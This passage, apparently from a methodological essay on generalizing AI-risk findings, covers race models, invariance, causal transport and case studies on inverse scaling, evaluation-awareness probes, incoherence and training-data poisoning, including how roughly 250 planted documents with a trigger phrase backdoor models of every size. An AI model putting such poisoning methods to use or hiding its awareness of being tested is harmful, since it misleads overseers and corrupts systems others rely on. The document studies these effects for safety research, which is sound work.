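The result about information would matter a great deal to governments because it seems to count against openness about AI capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager re-examined it in a model of competing states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They found that revealing capabilities can lower the risk if states learn that they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they learn that they are close and compete harder.

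The rule for winning is probably the most important assumption here. Emery-Xu and colleagues let races vary in how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of victory, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the earlier model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, so the race is as decisive as possible.

Changing only the rule that decides the winner can reverse the result, as a simple invented variant shows. The variant keeps two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 0.5, but a team's chance of winning is 50% plus its lead in score, so a lead of 0.1 gives it a 60% chance. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both know the gap in capability, the stronger team raises its safety level by a third of the gap and the weaker team lowers its own by the same amount.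 The stronger, safer team wins more often, so the average risk falls slightly, to about 49%. Under the original rule, the same information raised the risk from 75% to 83%. The results differ because, under the new rule, teams that discover they are equally capable have no reason to cut their precautions further.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team also chooses its precautions once and cannot find better ones later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes improvements in safety and models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimize its risks. If enmity is only moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. The result changes when enmity is high and the state is capable enough. Whether more enmity means more danger therefore depends on capability,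 since greater enmity need not lead a weak state that is behind to take the risk.

Another model, *The IAEA Solution*, lets the rivals make a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes reduce risk without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals. The original race model doesn't include this option, so it can't show that competition would still be dangerous if a deal were available.

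### When several models agree

Every model contains false assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the part that resembles the world or from a simplification. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed that scientists build several models of the same thing with different simplifications and look for results that the models share, since those are less likely to depend on any one simplification.

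The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this procedure, called robustness analysis, in more detail. Researchers first look for a result that a varied group of models shares, then for the causal structure that produces it in all of them. They can then state a hedged law that, other things being equal, the result will follow wherever this structure exists. Finally, they vary the assumptions further to see when the result no longer holds. His main example comes from models of predators and prey, which imply that a poison harmful to both, such as a general pesticide, will increase the proportion of prey. This result holds under many changes to the equations.

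In the race models, the claim that information raises risk fails this test because its truth depends on how decisive the race is. The claim that close races are dangerous holds up better. It is true under the original rules, it is one of the two effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues found, and it is consistent with a laggard using a risky technology only after catching up. But a capable and very hostile laggard behaves differently, and in the invented variant a close race is hardly more dangerous than any other.

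Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued against Levins in 1993 that agreement between models may reflect an assumption they all share. If that assumption is false, the models can all be wrong in the same way. Agreement is good evidence only if the models cover the realistic possibilities or if their errors are independent, and researchers rarely know that either is true. Weisberg accepts that robustness analysis can't confirm a claim about the world by itself. Researchers still have to find out whether the structure the models share exists in the world.

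The objection applies to both examples. The power-seeking theorems and Gallow's calculations both imply that agents tend to keep their options open, but both treat a very wide range of goals alike, an assumption Thorstad disputes for trained systems. The race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu both assume that greater safety means slower development. Robert Trager co-wrote both of the later models discussed in detail above, so they are less independent than models from two separate groups would be.

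A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* questioned that trade-off, suggesting that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI effective in the real world. An AI that ignores its instructions, for example, is both dangerous and a poor product. If such precautions speed a team up, competition encourages them, and only the remaining precautions belong in the model. Adding more teams to the model or changing what they know wouldn't reveal this, because every version would contain the same trade-off. Developers' records might reveal it if they showed which safety work delayed a release and which made the system good enough to sell.

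## Applying a claim to AI systems that were not tested

A claim drawn from tested AI systems applies to an untested one only if the relation between the factor and the outcome still holds despite the differences between the systems. Philosophers call a relation that continues to hold under changes *invariant*. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) proposed invariance as an alternative to the traditional view that every explanation must appeal to a law. Invariance suits claims about AI better because it comes in degrees, while laws are traditionally supposed to have no exceptions.

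### Changing the factor and changing the background

A relation between X and Y counts as invariant only if it holds under at least one *intervention* on X, which is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. The relation must also predict that this change will alter Y, or the intervention doesn't test it. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) gives the example of a barometer. A falling reading predicts a storm only because low air pressure causes both. If someone fixes the dial at readings chosen by a random number generator, the readings stop predicting storms.

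Any true generalization stays true despite changes that have nothing to do with it. In Woodward's example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. That would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had different leaders, but it would have been false if someone had added a penny. A researcher who reports that a trend held in twenty settings has therefore shown little unless those settings differ in something that might have affected the outcome.

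Both kinds of change matter to someone who wants to apply a claim. If a researcher predicts that a model will disobey more often when she lengthens its tasks from one hour to two, and it does, her claim about long tasks meets the minimum. The claim might also hold for tasks of up to twenty hours, or for other developers' models, but neither would imply the other.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, describe several ways in which one relation can be more invariant than another. One of their examples is a formula for the height of a plant:

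height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + error.

A formula based on the total water a gardener uses in a season may work for ordinary amounts, but it fails if the gardener pours on a large amount on the last day. Total water is too coarse a variable, and a formula with a separate term for each week's water would hold in more cases. The total computation used to train an AI model may be too coarse for the same reason. Developers can use it for initial training or for later training, and the same amount might affect a risk differently in each.

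Hitchcock and Woodward also require a relation to hold throughout some range around the actual values, not just at scattered points. They compare a formula that holds only at such points to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day. For example, a curve with enough bends can pass through the scores of all ten models in a study and still be wrong for every model size in between.

They think perhaps the most fundamental improvement is to turn part of the background into a variable. Galileo's law relates the time an object takes to fall to the height it falls from, but it fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws cover these cases because they include the planet's mass and radius. Similarly, the claim "larger models give more harmful answers" applies more widely if the author adds how the effect of size depends on safety training.

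However, a more general theory is not always more accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward note that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalizations based on direct observation often fit their own domain better than deeper theories do. A trend line fitted to one developer's models may give the best forecast for that developer's next small update but be useless for other developers' models.

No claim outside basic physics holds under every change, but researchers can ignore only changes that are too rare to matter for their purposes, like the comet in Lange's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists often expect their principles to hold when prices or people's information change. For AI, the relevant changes include new training data, new training methods and new tools. Developers make such changes in release after release, so researchers can't ignore them.

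### Why the minimum is too weak

In *Why do the Laws Explain Why?*, Lange objects that a relation can meet the minimum and still explain nothing. Coulomb's law gives the electrical force between charged bodies. Lange imagines a version that differs from the real law only for one combination of charges and distance, which never occurs. The altered law is therefore true of every pair of bodies that ever exists, and it is right about nearly all the other charges and distances they could have had. Lange thinks it has no explanatory power, at least in fundamental physics, because bodies conform to it only by obeying the real law.

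A trend in AI could have the same hidden flaw. A formula might fit every existing model and still fail on the next one, and no amount of data on those models would reveal the flaw. Researchers could anticipate the failure only if they understood why the formula works.

Lange's second example is even closer to the situation in AI. When a certain car is on a dry, flat road, pressing the gas pedal down by *x* inches produces an acceleration of *f*(*x*). This relation holds under many interventions on the pedal but would not have held if the engine had been changed. Lange concludes that the relation is too accidental to explain the car's acceleration, and that a relation's invariance must itself be invariant. In *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, he also observed that even an accidental truth can have a certain invariance.

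He recognizes that his full standard is too strict for most sciences. Outside fundamental physics, he asks only that generalizations be stable enough for their field's purposes. The pedal formula is good enough for someone driving that car, but not for someone buying next year's car, which may have a different engine. AI developers are usually in the buyer's position because they keep changing their systems. Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that the engine should be a variable in the formula. That seems right, but someone would then have to measure the pedal's effect with more than one engine.

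### Re-weighting effects for a new population

Once researchers have measured an effect in several backgrounds, they can sometimes calculate what it will be in a population with a different mix of them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this *transporting* a causal effect. In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and estimate its effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, they can use the formula

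P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here x is a value of the factor, y is the outcome and z is a background, such as an age group. P stands for probabilities in the studied population, and P\* for those in the new one. do(x) means that someone sets the factor to x, rather than only observing that value. Researchers take the probability of the outcome in each background from the study, multiply it by that background's share of the new population, and add up the results.

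In the earlier invented table, larger size raised the risk of a harmful answer from 2% to 6% in models without safety training and lowered it from 2% to 1% in models with it. Suppose that 80% of the models in a new population lack safety training. The risk in large models is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%, compared with 2% in small ones, so larger size raises the average risk by 3 percentage points. If only 10% lack safety training, the risk in large models is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%, so larger size lowers the average risk by 0.5 points, even though the effects measured in each group are the same.

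The answer also depends on whether the population is made up of models or conversations. If the 10% of models without safety training handled 80% of all conversations, greater size would lower the risk by 0.5 points for the average model but raise it by 3.0 points for the average conversation. A regulator worried about total harm would probably want the second figure.

Pearl and Bareinboim point out that some differences between populations don't matter when applying a trial's result from one to the other. If New Yorkers differ only in being more inclined to seek treatment, the treatment can still have the same effect on those who receive it, because the trial assigned it at random. Similarly, if developers start building more large models, this alone doesn't change how much size affects risk.

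### What the calculation requires

To use the formula, researchers need to know the factor's effect in every background that occurs in the new population, how common each background is there, and that the effect in each background is the same as in the study. The third requirement is the hardest to check because nobody has changed the factor in the new population and measured the result. Researchers have to rely on knowledge of how the factor works.

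Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a "selection diagram". Arrows run from causes to effects, and extra arrows mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. When researchers leave a variable unmarked, they assume its causes work the same way in both. If they mark every variable, they have no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, and they can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment.

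Re-weighting can also go wrong if researchers record a proxy for the background characteristic that matters. In a second example, they record people's language proficiency instead of their age. Proficiency does not affect the treatment or its outcome, but it is related to age, which does. Suppose people in New York are more proficient than people in Los Angeles. The average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged if New Yorkers are no older and just learn language skills sooner, but it may need adjusting if they are older. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from the proficiency records.

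For AI models, a published safety report might be a poor proxy for safety training. Perhaps, in a study, every developer that published a report had also given its models thorough safety training. If a new law then made all developers publish reports, re-weighting the study's results by the number of reports would make the new population look much safer than it was.

Another mistake is to treat something the risk factor causes as a background condition. Suppose that models which pass a difficult coding test give harmful answers 8% of the time and those which fail it do so 2% of the time, whatever their size. In a new population, 75% of large models and 25% of small ones pass, entirely because of the difference in size. The risk is then 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 2% = 6.5% in large models and 3.5% in small ones, so size adds 3 percentage points. Someone who applied the overall pass rate of 50% to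 both groups would get a risk of 5% for each and conclude that size made no difference. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for this situation uses the pass rate that each size produces in the new population.

### A background that nobody has observed

The most serious problem for AI is a new population that contains a background missing from the study. Imagine that 30% of next year's models have a new internal design and the other 70% are ordinary models with safety training. The average effect of size, in percentage points, is then

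0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × e,

where e is its effect in models with the new design. If researchers could show that e lies between −5 and 10, the average would lie between −2.2 and 2.3, and they wouldn't know even its direction. If they knew nothing about e, it could be anything from −100 to 100, since it is a difference between two percentages.

A developer about to build a single model with the new design is in a worse position than the regulator of this whole population. The weight on the unobserved background is 100% for that developer, so the formula provides no information, and collecting more data on ordinary models would not help.

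Without testing the new design, researchers can fill the gap only by making an assumption about it. For example, they could assume that the design changes the overall level of risk but not the effect of size. Pearl and Bareinboim's general results treat every variable as one that might alter the effect, but they note that researchers who are willing to rule out some interactions can transport more findings. The assumption still needs its own justification, and the success of earlier trends in ordinary models is only weak evidence for it.

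### What else has to be in place

Nancy Cartwright has studied the same problem in public policy. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, she responds to a movement in development economics to base predictions on randomized trials. A trial can show that a policy worked somewhere, but an official needs to know whether it will work in a new place. According to *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), this takes further evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places, and that at least some people in the new place have a complete set of *support factors*, the other things the policy needs to produce its effect.

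Jeremy Hardie, who wrote a guide to evidence-based policy with Cartwright, gives the example of security cameras. They can lead to arrests only if enough police are nearby. Hardie (2012) adds that if the cameras are meant to deter criminals, it may not matter whether courts accept the recordings as evidence. The support factors depend on how the cause works, so an official who knows only that cameras reduced crime on average in another city doesn't know which ones to look for.

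The claim that poor cybersecurity makes it easier to steal and misuse an AI model also depends on support factors. Someone has to want the model, be able to copy its very large files without the developer stopping them, and have either computers powerful enough to run it or a buyer to sell it to. A developer can check each of these factors for its next model before anyone tries to steal it.

This makes support factors useful where re-weighting fails. Suppose again that models disobey on long tasks because early instructions lose influence. Before giving a new kind of model any long tasks, a developer can measure, perhaps in an afternoon, whether early instructions lose influence in it. If they keep their full influence, the old cause is missing and the old results give no reason to expect disobedience. If they lose influence, the developer has a specific reason for concern, even though nobody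 has tested this kind of model on long tasks.

Support factors are less useful for estimating the size of an effect. Finding a complete set in some cases is enough to show that the factor will contribute to the outcome somewhere in the new population, but estimating how much harm it will do requires knowing how many cases have the set. Researchers may also have overlooked a support factor because it was present in every system they tested. For example, if every tested model received its instructions only once, at the start, nobody would have had reason to list this as a condition.

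### Counting families instead of prompts

When researchers can't identify all the relevant differences between models, they can at least measure how much their results vary from one kind of model to another. That measurement depends on what they count as a separate case. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that his colleagues often get this wrong. They may test hundreds of people with only a few pictures, stories or videos, and then make a claim about such materials in general. Their statistics account for variation between people but not between materials.

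One of his examples is a large replication of an experiment on eyewitness memory. Many laboratories took part, but they all showed participants the same video of a crime. The study couldn't measure how much the effect depended on that video, no matter how many people watched it.

AI researchers can make the same mistake with models. Ten thousand prompts give a precise estimate for the model that answered them, but that model is only one case. Models of different sizes in the same family are not fully separate cases either, because they have so much in common. If the claim is about untested families, the relevant sample size is the number of families tested.

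A formula shows why more prompts don't solve the problem. Suppose researchers test f families with n prompts each. The standard error measures how far their average is likely to be from the true average for all such families, and its square is roughly

b² ÷ f + w² ÷ (f × n),

where b is the spread between families and w is the spread between prompts. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. With a single family, researchers can't estimate b at all. This is a serious limitation of the study of evaluation awareness, in which most of the evidence about size within a family came from Gemma.

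In an invented example, researchers measure a risk score in eight model families and calculate how much it rises in each when model size increases tenfold. These slopes average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.08. To keep the example simple, each slope is exact, the slopes follow a bell curve and the families are independent.

The standard error of the average is 0.08 ÷ √8, or about 0.028. With only eight families, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.36 standard errors each way, from 0.03 to 0.17. The researchers can be fairly confident that the risk score rises with size *on average* across families like these.

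Someone about to train a ninth family needs a *prediction interval*, a range likely to contain that family's slope. It has to allow for both the spread between families and the uncertainty about the average, which combine to √(0.08² + 0.028²), or about 0.085. A formula common in reviews of medical trials uses a slightly larger multiplier, 2.45, which gives an interval from about −0.11 to 0.31.

| Invented example | 95% interval for the average slope | 95% interval for one new family |
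|---|---|---|
| 8 families | 0.03 to 0.17 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| 80 families, same average and spread | 0.08 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.26 |

Testing 80 families would make the average much more precise, but it would narrow the interval for a new family only a little, because the families themselves differ. Narrowing it much further requires finding out why they differ, for example by discovering that all the low slopes come from models with a certain kind of training.

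The claim can still be useful when the interval for a new family includes zero. With these figures, a ninth family has about an 86% chance of having a positive slope. That might justify extra testing of the larger models in that family, but it would be a mistake to report it as near certainty just because the interval for the average excludes zero.

### Families that resemble one another

The calculation assumed that the eight families were independent, which is unlikely. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, read the same papers and hire from one another. Some train new models on the outputs of existing ones. A company that downloads another company's model and trains it further has not created an independent family, even if it renames the model.

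In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. These similarities are a good reason not to assume that different model families are independent, though they don't prove that a risk grows with size at a similar rate in each family.

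If the slopes of any two families have a correlation of ρ, then f families provide only as much information about the average as

f ÷ (1 + (f − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With eight families and a correlation of 0.3, this is 8 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.6. The researchers can't learn this from the spread of their eight slopes, because whatever the families share makes the slopes look more consistent.

The prediction interval from −0.11 to 0.31 is still reasonable for a ninth family that shares the same data and habits as the others, because the shared influences affect it too. The interval is too narrow if another group develops the family separately, with different data and methods. The statistics can't show which case applies to a new model, so someone has to look at how its developer built it.

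### Saying where a result should hold

In *Constraints on Generality* (2017), the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed a simple way to make these judgments public. They recommended that every paper reporting an experiment include a statement of the populations to which its authors expect the findings to apply, with reasons. The statement should cover the participants, materials, procedure and any relevant features of the time and place. The authors should also say whether they know of anything else the result might depend on.

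In the study of the eight families, the participants are models and the materials are prompts. The researchers might say they expect the risk score to rise with size in most new families, for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that are trained mainly on public text and tested with English prompts in the developer's recommended format. They could cite the spread between families as their reason for writing "most". They might add that they don't know whether the trend holds in models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, because they tested none. They might also say they have no reason to think the trend depends on which company's chips the developer used.

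A statement like this is much more informative than "other things being equal", and other researchers can use it to work out which results would count against the claim. If scores fell with size in several new model families within the stated range, that would be evidence against it. A fall in a model that activates only some of its parameters would be a new finding about a case the researchers had left open.

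Researchers have some incentive to be vague about what must be true for their results to apply elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that listing threats to a result makes a researcher seem prudent, while stating the assumptions needed to apply it elsewhere invites criticism. They write that researchers therefore prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper on AI risk does both if it warns in its last section that its findings may not generalize but refers in its abstract to future models.

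## How published claims fared when new models were tested

Researchers have now tested several published claims about AI risk factors on models outside the original sample. The four claims below all concern model size, and one also concerns how long a model reasons. They aren't a random sample, because each attracted follow-up work, and a claim that seems to fail probably attracts more of it than one that holds. The results therefore aren't a reliable estimate of how often such claims hold.

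### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and concludes that language models "may show inverse scaling", meaning worse performance at larger scale. In the paper, a larger model is one that took more computation to train, because it has more parameters, learned from more data, or both.

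The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model has to write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Another redefines a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new definition. A third inserts the word "not" into ordinary quiz questions. People find these tasks easy, and paid checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on a sample from each. The organisers needed this check because anyone could create inverse scaling by marking right answers wrong.

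Contestants had to show how OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed on their task, so they might have picked tasks that exploited quirks of those models. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. On most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse in the majority of model series. This tested the results on new models, but only on ones in roughly the same range of sizes as the GPT-3 models.

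In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) went beyond that range by testing Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks, which the organisers had released before publishing their full account. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and took about 2,500 zettaFLOPs to train (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), against about 560 for the most heavily trained contest model. Wei and colleagues call this about five times as much. For ten of the tasks, they measured accuracy, the proportion of questions on which a model gives the right option the highest probability.

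"Inverse scaling can become U-shaped" reports that performance kept falling with scale on only four of eleven tasks. On six it fell and then rose again (a U-shaped pattern), and on one it rose throughout. The paper offers a speculative, untested explanation, which is that the U-shaped tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. With the negated questions, the distraction would be to answer as if the "not" weren't there. A small model would be unable to do either task and would guess. A medium-sized model would do the easier task and score worse than guessing, while a large enough model would ignore it and do the real one.

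The recovery was often modest, and on several U-shaped tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. The evidence about larger models also comes from one developer, and only one of its models had more parameters than every model in the contest.

Wei and colleagues also found that the trends depended on the prompt. When they put one solved example before each question, none of the four remaining tasks showed a steady decline. The trend became U-shaped on three tasks and flat on one. A claim about these tasks therefore needs a background condition, such as "when the prompt contains no solved example".

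None of this refutes the original claim, because "may" requires only that such tasks exist. Extending the downward trends to larger models would have been a mistake, since performance on seven of the 11 tasks didn't keep falling. McKenzie and colleagues themselves conclude that even the direction of a trend found in smaller models may not hold in larger ones, and they note that performance can also start to fall after improving.

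Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, later looked for similar effects by varying how much a model reasons before answering instead of its size. Longer reasoning did little harm to performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks that larger models had struggled with.

The researchers then designed new tasks to make accuracy fall as models reasoned for longer. In one task, they told the model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers didn't specify how long it should reason. Even on tasks designed to produce the effect, the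 result varied with the model and with whether the researchers specified the length of its reasoning.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, used ordinary benchmarks instead of specially built tasks. Small models did better on average than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%). When Hakim reran these problems on seven models, asking for brief answers cut the small models' lead from 44 percentage points to 15. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks.

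This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the prompt matters, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Hakim selected the 115 problems because small models had done better on them, and some of those leads must have been luck, so almost any change of prompt would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat. Also, large models in the main analysis have over 70 billion parameters, but the large group in the brevity experiment includes a model with 32 billion.

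### Awareness of being tested

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* made a bolder claim, based on a reported 15 models from four families. Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen because they suspected that its training data included test questions.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, building the probes from the same 203 pairs of prompts and scoring them on the same kind of test set. The scores again measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of prompt, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

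| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Best score at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

In Qwen 2.5 the scores rise, drop and partly recover. In Gemma 2 they fall steadily, and a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters has the highest score of all. With 200 prompts of each kind, a score near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the gap between the two largest Qwen models could easily be noise. The fall in Gemma 2, from 0.756 to 0.586, is several times too large to be noise.

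Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that Qwen's scores didn't rise with size, but Manek also checked their reason for leaving Qwen out. According to Manek, the evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, and nobody had looked for contamination in the test set that both studies used.

Manek tested for memorisation in two ways. The first test gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the real one. A model that had memorised the questions should reproduce the rest, but the overlap was low for every model (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1). Qwen's average was slightly higher than the other families', though not by enough to set it apart. The second test measured how predictable the questions were to each model compared with similar text. Memorised text should be more predictable, but the questions were less predictable for all 11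 models. These results are evidence against simple memorisation. They don't rule out that a model was trained on a lot of general writing about AI testing, and the comparison text partly overlapped with the questions.

Chaudhary and colleagues kept Gemma-3-27B, although its best-performing layer was the third, which didn't fit the pattern in the rest of its family. They left out Qwen-2.5-32B, whose best layer was the second. They suggested that something common to both families might explain both results. If an unusual pattern across layers is a reason to leave out Qwen-2.5-32B, it is also a reason to leave out Gemma-3-27B, or at least to report the trend without it.

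Excluding Qwen added an unstated hedge to the claim, "except in contaminated families". That exception doesn't cover Gemma 2, where awareness fell with size and Manek's checks found no clear sign of memorisation. The universal claim therefore looks false, though awareness may still grow with size in some families, including Gemma 3, the next generation from the same developer.

Manek's study isn't conclusive. It is a workshop paper by one independent researcher, and it covers three model families and one test set, with no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Apart from Qwen 2.5, it tests different versions of the models from those Chaudhary and colleagues tested, so it doesn't show that their measurements were wrong.

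The measures also differ. Chaudhary and colleagues used the score's distance from 0.5 in either direction. A layer that scored 0.2 would count as strong awareness, because the probe separates the prompts well but with the labels reversed. Manek reports the highest score in any layer, which would miss such a layer. The decline in Gemma 2 might look different if someone recalculated it by the original method.

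Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the 27-billion one 51%, which is about chance. The small Llama model with the highest probe score was also right 51% of the time, counting only the 60% of its answers that Manek could interpret. These models often couldn't report the difference that the probe had detected, so a probe score alone isn't enough to forecast deceptive behaviour.

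### Corrupting a model through its training data

In data poisoning, someone adds bad examples to a model's training data to try to change its behaviour. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that larger models are increasingly vulnerable to it. They tried to make models treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive, and measured how often the models misjudged negative texts containing the name. They tested one model at three sizes (770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters) and gave each size 100 bad examples.

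According to a later summary in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the smallest model misjudged about 40% of the texts and the two larger ones misjudged nearly all of them. But in a second experiment, which aimed to make the models useless at other tasks, the two smaller models did about equally badly and the largest was less vulnerable. The general claim about larger models therefore rested on one of two experiments with a single model family.

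Bowen and colleagues tested it much more thoroughly, on 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models further on data that included a small share of one kind of bad example: harmful answers, politically biased answers, or code with a security flaw that appears only in a certain year. They scored how far each model displayed the bad behaviour, from 0 to 1, and measured the change in that score.

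Larger models generally picked up more of the unwanted behavior. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and biased answers (p = 0.022), but not for flawed code (p = 0.129). Gemma 2 was the clear exception, as its larger models seemed less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that this reversal was real for harmful answers, and over 99% for biased ones.

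The researchers handled the exception well by keeping Gemma 2 in the main analysis and also reporting that, without it, the trend was significant for all three kinds of bad example. They suggested that Gemma 2's training might explain the reversal, since developers can train small models on the outputs of larger ones, or that its smallest model might be unusually easy to corrupt. They tested neither idea, so the reversal remains unexplained.

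Gemma 2 is also the family in which Manek found that awareness of testing fell as models got larger. This may be a coincidence. But a researcher who had concluded from the poisoning results that size has a different effect in Gemma 2 could have predicted Manek's finding. That prediction would have been better evidence for the conclusion than any explanation after the fact.

In all these comparisons, the models of different sizes learned from equally large datasets with the same number of bad examples, so the bad examples' share of the data was also the same. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the number and the share can't both stay the same. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied this situation by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount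 of text proportional to its size. The bad documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, and the researchers measured how much less predictable its text became.

About 250 bad documents were enough to corrupt models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The models also became corrupted at similar points in training, so the larger ones probably didn't need many more or many fewer documents.

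Whether size increases vulnerability therefore depends on what is held constant. The table gives Souly and colleagues' figures for their smallest and largest models, except for the last row, which is calculated from them. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model processes.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
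| Share of the text that 250 bad documents make up | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Bad documents if the share is 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |

The two models are about equally vulnerable when each is trained on 250 bad documents. If bad documents instead make up the same share of each model's training data, the larger model is more vulnerable because it is trained on over 20 times as many. For example, if the share is so low that the small model's data contains only 100 bad documents, too few to corrupt it, the large model's data would contain about 2,200, far more than it takes to corrupt that model.

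Comparing models trained on the same number of bad documents is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who can plant only a limited number, while comparing models trained on the same share of them is more useful to someone who thinks a certain fraction of all public text is bad. Neither comparison isolates the effect of parameter count. The experiments by Wan and Bowen come closer, because their larger models had no extra data.

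Souly and colleagues did not refute the earlier claim. Their main experiments concern initial training and test whether models produce gibberish, whereas the earlier ones concern later training and test for harmful or biased answers. They also found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share in later training, but they tested this mainly at a single model size, 8 billion parameters. They did overturn the assumption that larger models would be safer because they are trained on more clean text. Anyone who claims that larger models are easier to corrupt, "other things being equal", now has to specify whether the number of bad documents or their share is held constant.

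### Size, reasoning and incoherence

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a very capable AI might be a "hot mess" instead of single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. He supported this with a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

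Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took the question to experiments on language models. Sohl-Dickstein is one of them, so this is not an independent test. They asked each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes, as when it picks a different option each time. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

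incoherence = variance ÷ error.

A model can become more incoherent while becoming more consistent, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.10, so its error is 0.50 and its incoherence is 20%. A large model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, so its error is only 0.10 but its incoherence is 50%. Someone who reads that the large model is more incoherent could easily think its answers vary more, when they vary half as much.

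The results for size were mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Incoherence also rose with size in an artificial task, in which they trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. The larger networks had less error overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

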